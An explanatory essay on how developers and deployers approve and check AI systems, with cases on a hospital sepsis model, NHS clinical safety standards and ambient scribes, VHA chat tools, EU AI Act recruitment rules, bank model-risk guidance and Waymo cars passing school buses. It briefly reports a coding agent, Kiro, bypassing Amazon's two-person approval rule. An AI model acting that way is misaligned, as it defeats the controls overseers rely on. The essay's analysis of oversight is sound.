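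Local testing seems to have improved since then. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated at least some of it for accuracy. That is not directly comparable with the 61%, because the brief's own figure for 2023 was 80%. A better sign of progress is that the share testing all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71%. Hospitals reported all this themselves, and a "yes" could mean a study like the one at Mass General Brigham or a quick check in a spreadsheet. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy.

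It is also unclear who gives final approval. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said several people or bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. Several checks can be useful, but if four bodies are accountable and none has to sign the decision, each may assume that another has tested the model.

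Small hospitals face a statistical problem as well as a shortage of money. Suppose a hospital wants to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of sepsis cases it needs is

$n = \dfrac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 369$

MetroHealth, a large public hospital in Cleveland, had 1,850 cases in just over a year, so it could reach 369 in about eleven weeks. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one of them would need more than three years to reach 369, and Epic might have replaced the model by then.

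A smaller test can still reveal a large failure. With 51 cases, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. A hospital couldn't use that result to set a precise threshold, but it could distinguish a model that catches 60% of cases from one that catches a third, as the original model did at Michigan.

### What federal rules leave to the hospital

A federal regulator could do part of this work once for everyone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. According to the National Law Review, software is probably exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options rather than commands, and explains its reasoning well enough for a clinician to judge it.

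The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the new text drops two considerations: the risk that people defer to automated advice and the urgency of the decision. Both matter for a sepsis alarm. Law firms disagree about how much has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift.

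For sepsis alarms, the change may be smaller than it looks. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, notes that the FDA still lists time-critical alarms, including sepsis alerts, as examples of devices. The agency has authorised at least one other sepsis tool. But the guidance is not binding, and neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues mention an FDA authorisation for Epic's model.

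Before the model was sold, reviewers could have asked how Epic defined sepsis and whether antibiotic orders were driving the score, but they could not have told Michigan to use a threshold of 14 and Emory to use 37. A national decision based on one hospital's results could also have been wrong. In the 2026 comparison, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, so a ban based on the worst site would have taken a fairly good model away from the best one.

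### Sharing the cost of the test

About 200 organisations run one of the model's two versions. If each needed a year of one specialist's time to test it (a guess), the total would be about 200 years of skilled work on a single product. Hospitals use many others, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, based on a 2025 survey, suggests that the number is growing.

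Most of that work needs to be done only once. One group can define sepsis, decide which predictions count and write the code. Each hospital then has to run the code on its own records and choose an alert threshold its staff can manage. The 2026 study worked in much the same way. Each of the four health systems analysed its own data, and the researchers pooled the results without sharing patient records. Small hospitals could join such a group and use its analysts.

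Epic could pay for the shared work, since it profits from the model and already supplies the software that stores the data. It should not choose the definition of sepsis or evaluate the results, because its own definition made the first version look better than it was. The hospital would keep the final decision for its own wards, as under National Health Service standards in England, which require approval from both the developer and the deployer.

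Hospitals would also have to publish what they find. A hospital that switches off a bad model protects only its own patients, and others running the same version may not hear about it for years. Michigan's first study came out in June 2021, but its data ended in October 2019. Other hospitals could have learned of the problem much sooner from a public register of each site's version, threshold and missed cases.

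## The NHS in England: developer and deployer both sign

A hospital in England is supposed to have two safety assessments before it switches on a product like Epic's sepsis model, one from the manufacturer and one of its own. Under National Health Service (NHS) standards, DCB0129 covers companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers organisations that deploy them. Both standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, so they predate the AI tools that doctors now use to write their notes.

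### What each side has to produce

The developer and the deployer each appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient, how serious each would be and what reduces the risk. Each then summarises its safety case in a clinical safety case report.

The manufacturer writes one safety case for all its customers, but each deployer has to write its own because DCB0160 covers the risks in the deployer's own setting. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that this holds even if another hospital has already assessed the same product.

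The officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. Oskrochi and colleagues put the training at only 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules that trainees work through alone.

*The Clinical Safety Officer*, a guide by the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, explains that the officer who signs makes sure that a suitable safety process exists and that people have followed it. The officer is not personally accountable for the product's safety, which remains the responsibility of top management. Safehand still values the signature. Its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 Standards Part 1* (2025) describes a "very personal sense of jeopardy" that makes clinicians think hard about a risky product, presumably because they have a professional reputation to lose.

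On paper, this is a much clearer sign-off than OpenAI's "we decided to launch". A named clinician approves a written argument, and NHS England tells organisations, in the adopters' edition of *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, not to adopt a technology that fails the standards. In practice, an officer's ability to stop a purchase depends on the managers. Oskrochi and colleagues, some of whom do this work themselves, write that officers often have to challenge senior decision-makers during procurement, and that inexperienced officers find this harder.

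Both sides also have to keep their safety cases up to date. The manufacturer must reassess the risks when it changes the product or hears of a clinical incident. The deployer must review them when an update arrives and when it retires the system. This could be a lot of work for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, which reported an average of 107 digital tools each. If every tool had four significant updates a year (a guess), the average trust would have about eight reviews to do every week.

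### How binding the standards are

NHS bodies must "have regard to" the two clinical risk management standards, which roughly means they must take them into account and need a good reason to depart from them. The developers' edition of NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* overstates this duty by calling compliance "legally required".

Parliament has since provided stronger powers. The law has allowed NHS information standards to carry a duty to comply since 7 July 2025, and has allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers since 5 February 2026. NHS England says the 2018 versions still carry only the older duty, but it expects future revisions to use the new powers.

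That revision is under way. NHS England had launched a review by December 2024, partly because of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). All 11 focus groups it held in the first half of 2025 wanted the standards to remain mandatory and named AI among the subjects that the standards fail to cover properly. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach before rewriting the standards.

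### A missing drug allergy

An *ambient scribe* is an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Suppose a patient sees her family doctor about a sore knee and mentions on her way out that penicillin once gave her a severe rash. The scribe writes an accurate note about the knee but leaves out the rash. The doctor reads the note, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Six months later, another doctor sees no allergy in the record and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

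Elham Asgari and colleagues measured errors of this kind in *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (2025). The Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, gives their main results in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The AI left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information. Of these omissions, 17% were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also made things up at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those fabrications were major.

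Multiplying the rates gives about six major omissions and seven major fabrications per 1,000 sentences, if both rates are per sentence. A doctor is more likely to catch the fabrications because they are in the text she reads. The study did not look at allergies specifically. Its error rates also depended on the instructions given to the AI, so a hospital can't assume they apply to the scribe it has bought.

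The omission in the example could have several causes, and the manufacturer and the doctor's practice can each investigate only part of the problem.

| What goes wrong | What the manufacturer can test | What only the practice can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The microphone misses the remark | Accuracy with various accents and background noise | How noisy its rooms are and how its own patients speak |
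| The summary leaves the remark out | How often the AI drops an allergy in test consultations | Whether staff have changed the template or added instructions |
| The allergy is in the note but never reaches the record's allergy list | Whether the product can write to such a list | Whether the link works with its own set-up |
| The doctor approves the note without noticing | How often doctors in a trial catch planted omissions | How much time its doctors have between patients |

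The omission in the last row is the hardest error to control, because the draft reads well and contains no false statement for the doctor to notice. To find the gap, she has to remember a passing remark from a conversation in which she took no notes, perhaps with the next patient already waiting. She could check the full transcript, but then the scribe would save her little time. She may also know about the allergy so well that the note seems complete to her and misleads only the next doctor.

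A manufacturer can make some omissions easier to see, for example by giving every note an allergy line that reads "not discussed" if the AI found nothing. A doctor who has just heard about a rash is more likely to notice that false statement than a missing line. But if the AI filled the line with "no known allergies", the next doctor would have even less reason to ask.

### What NHS England asks of hospitals and practices

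NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing information and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, among the risks. Under the guidance, organisations should get the manufacturer's safety case, write their own and have users review every output before anyone acts on it. They should also audit the notes using data they collect and analyse independently of the manufacturer. Pilot projects must still meet the standards and may last no more than four months.

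Under the guidance, a product's legal status also depends partly on how easily users can check its output. A tool that only produces a transcript is probably not a medical device, because a qualified user can easily verify the text. A tool that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is a medical device, and if so, the medicines regulator also oversees it.

Auditing works better for some failures than for others. Suppose a scribe drops one in 500 of the allergies that patients mention (an invented rate). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such omission, the practice would need to check

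$n = \dfrac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1/500)} \approx 1{,}500$

consultations in which a patient mentioned an allergy. At five minutes each, that is 125 hours of work, and it is possible only if the supplier still has the recordings. A family practice can't do this, but a manufacturer with a large set of test recordings can. The practice is better placed to find a cruder local fault, such as a broken link that never fills in the allergy list, which a few dozen checks would probably reveal.

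NHS England does little of this checking itself. It keeps a national register of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Some supplier contracts add a third approval. Under the terms in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, its Clinical Safety Group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" after reviewing evidence that includes the manufacturer's hazard log and safety case.

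### Most tools have neither signature

No central body monitors whether NHS organisations follow the two standards, so Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 organisations in early 2025. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital tools, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

Of the deployments with usable answers, 17.3% had both safety cases, 8.7% had only the manufacturer's, 4.6% had only the deployer's and 70.1% had neither. The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question. In the median trust, about a quarter of the tools had both.

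The survey covered digital tools and did not report AI products separately, so the rate for ambient scribes could be better or worse. It counted documents, but a missing document doesn't prove that nobody assessed the risk. Organisations also disagreed about what to count, with some trusts reporting three tools and others more than 1,000. Two of the four researchers sell clinical safety services and would gain from stricter enforcement. Still, the organisations supplied the figures themselves and had no obvious reason to make themselves look bad. The chair of a national council of Clinical Safety Officers called the findings "alarming" but was not surprised, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

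Some of the tools without safety cases are old systems that hospitals bought before they took the standards seriously. The same council argued in 2024 that a system that has run for years without trouble is probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with the example of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. In one company's record software, it seemed to run without trouble from 2009 to 2016 but was giving wrong scores, which affected at least 260,000 people.

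Full compliance is possible, at least for organisations with a moderate number of tools. Thirteen organisations reported having both safety cases for every tool they used, and the largest of these had 50 tools.

### Chat tools for American veterans

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the public health system for former members of the US armed forces, gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and VA GPT, that they could use with patient information. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the VHA, built VA GPT itself, so it was both developer and deployer of that tool.

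On 15 January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Two small teams ran the work together informally, and neither coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the chat tools.

According to the inspectors' final report of 11 June, staff used the tools much as English doctors use ambient scribes. Of the 135 prompts employees had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising a patient's care. VHA was also piloting a purpose-built scribe, which it classed as "high-impact" and therefore had to test before use and monitor in use. It did not class the chat tools as high-impact, although a clinician could paste a transcript into them and get much the same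 kind of note.

VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. The VA Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes something new. One leader said the official approach was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice meant the clinician reading the draft.

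VHA's system for reporting errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and nothing marked a note as AI-written. If a missing allergy led to a bad reaction, staff might well report a medication error without knowing that a chat tool had written the note. The inspectors did not document any harm. The military news site Task & Purpose points out that the January memorandum was only two pages long and cited no specific cases of patients at risk.

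The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. Their standardised prompts had already passed peer review, and they checked the output against the sources. VHA's clinicians had tip sheets and training, but nobody had tested the prompts they shared.

VHA accepted the recommendations, one of them only "in principle". It plans to set rules by April 2027 for clinical use of the tools, including tests before deployment and continued monitoring. It also wants to add AI to its error reports.

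The English standards would not fit general chatbots easily. A company that sells an ambient scribe knows that doctors will use it to write notes and can test it for that. The maker of a general chatbot may never have intended it for clinical use, and a doctor who writes her own prompt for consultation notes has in effect designed a new product. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check that their organisation has approved a tool before using it, but this only works if they know the rule and follow it.

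### When each signer relies on the other

Two signatures may make both signers less careful. Suppose a careful reviewer misses one hazard in five. If the manufacturer and the hospital each review the product carefully and independently, only 4% of hazards will get past both. If the hospital copies the manufacturer's hazard log, it will miss the same 20% that the manufacturer missed. If they review independently but each misses half the hazards because it relies on the other to check, 25% will get past both, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

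There is some evidence of such reliance in England. One organisation told Oskrochi and colleagues that it did not ask for the manufacturer's safety case when buying software, because suppliers "should provide this by default". It also said it kept no record of whether they had. In the 4.6% of deployments with only a deployer's safety case, the deployer had apparently signed without a manufacturer's case on file, although the standards expect it to check that the manufacturer has complied. The researchers also know of safety cases that were barely altered templates or copies of another organisation's work.

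But old systems, disagreement about which products the standards cover and the lack of enforcement seem more likely than over-reliance to be the main causes. In 70% of the deployments, there was no signature for anyone to rely on.

Making one side responsible for everything would not solve the problem either, because the manufacturer of the scribe can't know how rushed the doctors are and the practice can't check 1,500 recordings. It would be better for the manufacturer to list every hazard it expects the practice to control, and for the practice's officer to have to accept each one in writing or turn the product down. For example, the manufacturer might write that the scribe drops one allergy in 500 and that the doctor needs to notice. The officer would then have to ask whether the doctors have time to do so.

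Someone outside the developer and deployer should also read the safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of manufacturers' safety cases, preferably public, and a way for trusts to share assessments and warn one another about incidents. Sharing would save work but also make copying easier. An inspector could discourage copying by comparing a sample of safety cases with what happens on the wards. The focus groups asked for closer links between the standards and regular inspections.

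Liability already gives the deployer a reason to be careful. A trust cannot hand its duty of care to a supplier, so NHS England warns that a patient's claim may fall on the trust if nobody can establish which other party is liable, or if the supplier lacks sufficient cover. The same rule weakens the manufacturer's incentive to be careful, since somebody else may pay for its mistakes. A trust can correct this in the contract, for example by making the supplier pay if the scribe leaves more than an agreed share of allergies out of its notes, but the trust would then have to measure the omissions.

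## The EU AI Act: the developer certifies and the deployer must watch

The European Union's AI Act divides safety work between developer and deployer, as the NHS standards do, but for most systems only the developer has to certify the system. For example, the company that makes a tool for ranking job applicants certifies that the tool meets the Act's requirements. The employer that buys it must then use it properly and monitor it for problems. The Act uses "operator" to mean any business in the supply chain, including the employer, but not the recruiter who uses the tool.

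### What the developer certifies

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications, and recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores. Annex III of the Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 6 exempts software that does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers software that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to judge them automatically, so this tool would be very unlikely to qualify.

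The rules for such tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 111, a tool already on the market by that date is exempt from the rules until its developer significantly changes the design. A tool meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a tool in 2027 and use it for years without anyone having certified it.

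Before selling a new tool, the developer must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance (Article 9) and examine the training data for bias (Article 10). It must also write instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known risks (Article 13). The instructions must report how well the tool works for particular groups of people, but only "when appropriate".

The developer then carries out a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. For recruitment tools, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", meaning the developer checks its own work. Under Article 47, the developer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance, and keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It also adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in an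 EU database. If it later modifies the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

The declaration is a real sign-off because the developer may not sell the tool without it. But the company that signs it also profits from the sale, and no outsider has to look at the evidence first.

Article 43 requires a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved, in only a few situations. One is biometric identification, such as face recognition, if official technical standards don't exist or the developer has not fully applied them. Another is a product such as a medical device, if the separate law on that product already requires an outside assessment. The European Commission can extend the requirement to recruitment tools, after considering whether self-assessment is working and whether there are enough assessors.

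This division isn't based on how easily people can notice a failure. If a camera system mistakes a man for a wanted criminal, he will usually learn of the mistake and may be able to prove it. A rejected applicant can rarely do either, yet her case has no outside assessor. Lawmakers may have given more weight to how badly each failure can hurt someone.

### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties under the Act. The employer must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

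The employer must suspend use of the tool and inform the developer and the national authority if it has reason to think the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. It must also report serious incidents immediately. Under Article 3, serious incidents include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

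On paper, several parties can stop the tool. Article 14 requires a design that lets the recruiter override or ignore a ranking. The employer can suspend the tool, and Article 20 requires the developer to fix, withdraw or disable a tool that breaks the rules. Public authorities can order it off the market. But none of them has a reason to act until somebody notices the failure.

Some deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys the ranking tool would have to describe who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the tool and how people can complain. It would have to send the results to the authority but wouldn't need to wait for approval.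 A supermarket chain that buys the same tool to hire cashiers wouldn't have to do this assessment.

An employer can also become a "provider", the Act's word for the developer, without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if it sells a high-risk system under its own name, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruiter who pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking may have changed its purpose in this way. Her employer would then have to carry out the tests, write the documentation and sign the declaration. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help, but it can easily avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer would then have to certify, without that help, a model that it cannot inspect.

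Many employers may not know that they have duties under the Act. A consultant who helps deployers prepare for it writes that deployers often treat Article 26 as "the vendor's job" (*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). This is one person's experience from before the postponement, but it is consistent with the English survey in which most digital tools had no safety case from either the developer or the deployer.

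### Who would notice that a good applicant was rejected?

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them could do it well (the numbers are invented). The tool shortlists 100 applicants, 60 of whom are suitable. The recruiter finds that three in five of the people she interviews are good candidates, compared with one in five if she had picked names at random, so she has good reason to be pleased with the tool.

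The other 140 suitable applicants are among the 900 whom she never meets. Even a perfect tool would have left out 100 of them, because the shortlist has only 100 places. The remaining 40 lost their places to weaker candidates.

Now suppose that 40 of the 200 suitable applicants had taken a career break to look after children. The tool shortlists 4 of those 40 (10%) but 56 of the other 160 (35%). The recruiter interviews four good people who had taken a break and sees nothing odd. To spot the problem, she would need to know how many people who had taken a break applied and how many of them were suitable.

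The applicants can't see it either. Each knows that she was rejected and, under Article 26, that the employer used an AI tool, but she has not read the other 999 applications. Waiting a year doesn't help, because the employer will know how well its hires are doing, but nobody will know how the rejected applicants would have done.

To create the missing comparison, the employer could draw 100 rejected applications at random and have recruiters read them without seeing the scores. In the example, they would find about 16 suitable people, roughly four of whom had taken a career break. Four in 16 is a much higher share than the four in 60 on the shortlist, but with such small numbers the difference would only justify a closer look. The check would take about 17 hours at ten minutes per application. Its main weakness is that the recruiters may share the tool's bias, especially if the tool was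 trained on their past decisions.

A paired test avoids that weakness because nobody has to judge who is suitable. The tester gives the tool the same application twice, once with a career break and once without, and compares the scores. The developer is the better party to run this test because it can try thousands of pairs before the first sale. However, the test detects only the kinds of bias that somebody thought to look for.

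The Act gives the developer a clear reason to run paired tests, since it must look for bias. It is less clear whether the employer has to read any rejected applications. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the developer writes. If the developer leaves rejected applicants out of those instructions, an employer that never reads a rejected application could argue that it has complied. The developer therefore has considerable influence over how closely its customers check its product.

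### The case for giving the deployer the last word

The employer does know things that the developer can't, such as what the job involves and what it has promised its staff. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Zexun Wang (2026) bases a general argument about AI agents on this kind of local knowledge. The paper is partly a reply to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argued in June 2026 that frontier models should undergo technical testing and that somebody should block or reverse a release that doesn't meet high safety standards. Wang accepts this for dangerous capabilities but denies that developers should therefore decide what an agent may do inside a customer's business.

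Under the proposal, the developer, or another authority above the deployer, decides whether to release a capability at all, through something like OpenAI's internal approval chain. The deployer decides, under its own rules, whether an agent may take a particular action. If an action raises both kinds of risk, both authorities must agree.

In one of Wang's examples, an agent is about to send a document to an outside law firm. The developer can train the model to refuse obviously unsafe transfers, but can't know whether the client has approved this firm, or whether the agent is about to use a company account or a personal one. In another example, an agent changes the settings of a payment system. The developer sees an ordinary command, while the deployer knows whether a mistake would stop sales. Wang describes a developer that decides such matters as having "authority without consequence".

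The paper compares the two arrangements on six criteria.

| Criterion | What it asks | Developer decides | Deployer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does the decision-maker bear the legal, commercial and other consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it tell apart actions that look alike but differ under local rules? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does approval still work when the organisation uses agents from several suppliers? | Weak | Strong |
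| Evidentiary closure | Does a record remain of the action, the rules and the review? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can it see dangerous capabilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving a few AI companies more power? | Weak | Strong |

The deployer scores best on five of the six criteria, but the scores are Wang's own judgements, not measurements. The criteria also favour this result, since portability and a lasting record are the main advantages claimed for an approval system that Wang (2026) had already proposed in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*. Wang acknowledges in the later paper that its closeness to this system creates a risk of bias. A reader who cared most about catastrophic misuse could give the fifth criterion more weight than the other five combined and reach the opposite result.

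The score for context sensitivity is the most convincing, because the decisive facts in the examples are local. The "moderate" for deployers on seeing dangerous capabilities seems high, since no customer could have found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before OpenAI did. On the first criterion, Wang cites an IBM survey in which two thirds of technology chiefs said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. That is a good reason to match responsibility with control, but making developers answer for more would also achieve this.

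### Approving one action at a time

In Wang's approval system, every consequential action has a certificate that passes through five checkpoints. The system first checks whether the agent may take that kind of action. It then opens a record, notes the assumptions behind the action, obtains any required approval and records the outcome. The certificate also states how far the approval step can be enforced, because reviewers in some set-ups can only comment on an action, not hold it back.

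That last detail matters in cases like Kiro, the coding agent that bypassed Amazon's two-person rule. With an accurate certificate, Amazon would have known beforehand that the rule did not bind the agent, though the certificate alone would not have stopped it. The approach suits actions that are rare, damaging and hard to reverse, such as deleting a database. Wang's reference implementation shows that the design can run, but not that organisations using it have fewer accidents.

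Having a person review each action suits frequent small decisions less well. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours, or the full working day of four people. An organisation will either let most actions through automatically or give its reviewers so little time that they approve nearly everything. Somebody then has to decide which actions can go through without review, and that decision is again an approval of the whole system.

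### When outsiders bear the consequences

Wang's central premise is that the deployer should decide because it bears the consequences. When an agent breaks the deployer's own payment system, the deployer does bear most of them. But when the ranking tool rejects a good applicant, the applicant loses a job, while the employer hires somebody slightly worse. Applying the first criterion strictly would give applicants the final say, which is impractical when 1,000 people are competing for one post.

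The law can pass some of the loss back to the employer, but only if somebody discovers the fault. Suppose that an unfair rejection costs an applicant €20,000 and that the employer has a 2% chance of having to compensate her in full. The employer then expects to pay

$0.02 \times 20{,}000 = 400$

euros. It has no financial reason to spend €1,000 on a check that would prevent the loss, even though the check is clearly worth its price to the two of them together. The less visible the failure, the weaker the employer's incentive to look for it.

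The paper answers five objections to deployer authority, but none of them concerns ordinary harm to people outside the organisation. The first is about catastrophic risk, which the paper leaves to developers. The others are that deployers vary in quality, that they can't see hidden faults, that many would rather leave the work to the developer, and that an organisation with a single supplier may not need its own system. Wang could reply that deployers must obey the law and that public rules protect outsiders. That is sensible, but it makes the deployer's authority less final, because a public body would need the power to overrule the deployer.

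Wang argues that developers should deal with hidden faults by disclosing more and warning their customers better, and that the deployer should still decide. This works if the developer knows about the fault and the deployer can act on the warning. For example, if the developer tells an employer that the tool marks down career breaks, the employer can switch it off. But if the developer never ran the paired test, it won't know about the fault and can't disclose it.

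Approving actions one at a time doesn't fill this gap. Each of the 900 rejections may look reasonable and carry a valid certificate and a recruiter's name, but the unfairness appears only when somebody compares hundreds of them. A complete set of certificates would make that comparison much easier, so Wang's system may be more useful to a later auditor than to the person approving each decision.

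### How banks check models they bought

American banks have tried deployer approval for longer than most. In 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued guidance, SR 11-7, on the models that banks use for lending, trading and other decisions. Its core idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical review by people who did not build the model and don't depend on its success. These reviewers need the skill to find the model's weaknesses and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a website for risk managers, financial technology firms, insurers and asset managers also based their rules on the guidance because nothing else was as concrete.

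The guidance also applied to models that banks bought. A supplier may keep its code secret, so the bank's reviewers have to test the model without seeing the code. They can change one input at a time and watch the result, compare the model with a simpler one, or check its predictions against what happened to the bank's own customers. Hospitals did much the same with Epic's sepsis model where their researchers chose to, but bank supervisors expected it of every bank they covered.

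An employer could copy the arrangement by giving somebody outside the recruitment department the time to test the ranking tool and the power to suspend it. But that person's independence would not show whether rejected applicants would have done the job well. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they learn which borrowers fail to repay but not whether the people they turned down would have repaid. A bank can find out by lending small amounts to a few randomly chosen applicants who fell just below the cut-off. An employer can likewise interview a few applicants whom the tool rejected.

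In April 2026 the three federal banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with a new letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RiskTemplate puts the old threshold at $1 billion. According to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the core of the framework remains, but the regulators are less prescriptive about validation, governance and models from outside suppliers.

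The guidance has also lost force. It sets no enforceable standards, and according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank's model reviewers could previously tell a reluctant manager that examiners would object. That argument is now much weaker, and effective challenge depends on managers having to take reviewers seriously.

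The change matters most for AI agents. The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes that phrase from the bulletin of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Other AI models remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank therefore has federal guidance for checking a conventional credit-scoring model, but not an agent that reads loan applications and writes to the applicants.

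The regulators had some reason to exclude agents, since rules written in 2011 for statistical models fit them badly, and a poor standard can be worse than none. The exclusion doesn't forbid banks from applying those rules to agents anyway, and RiskTemplate advises risk teams to prepare for separate guidance on AI. Until that guidance arrives, an American bank has roughly the authority over an agent that Wang wants it to have, but no federal standard for how independently or thoroughly it must check the agent before deploying it.

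## Waymo and school buses in Austin: those who saw the failures could not stop the cars

Unlike a bank, which can refuse to use a supplier's model it distrusts, a school district has no choice about the driverless cars on its streets. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, and more than ten other American cities. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo cars driving past while children were getting on or off.

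A stopped school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign because a child may be about to cross the road. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, and the district had no authority over the company's permission to operate.

### What the bus cameras recorded

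The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide whether a clip shows an offence. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the police then mail a citation to the car's registered owner, so Waymo receives the citations for its cars.

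In September 2025 a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October in response to a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Atlanta case prompted Austin ISD, which had not been looking for driverless cars, to review its own recordings. Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, an assistant police chief said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

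The recordings showed 12 illegal passes by October. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district's lawyers asked Waymo on 29 October to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem. Waymo replied on 5 November that software updates were in place.

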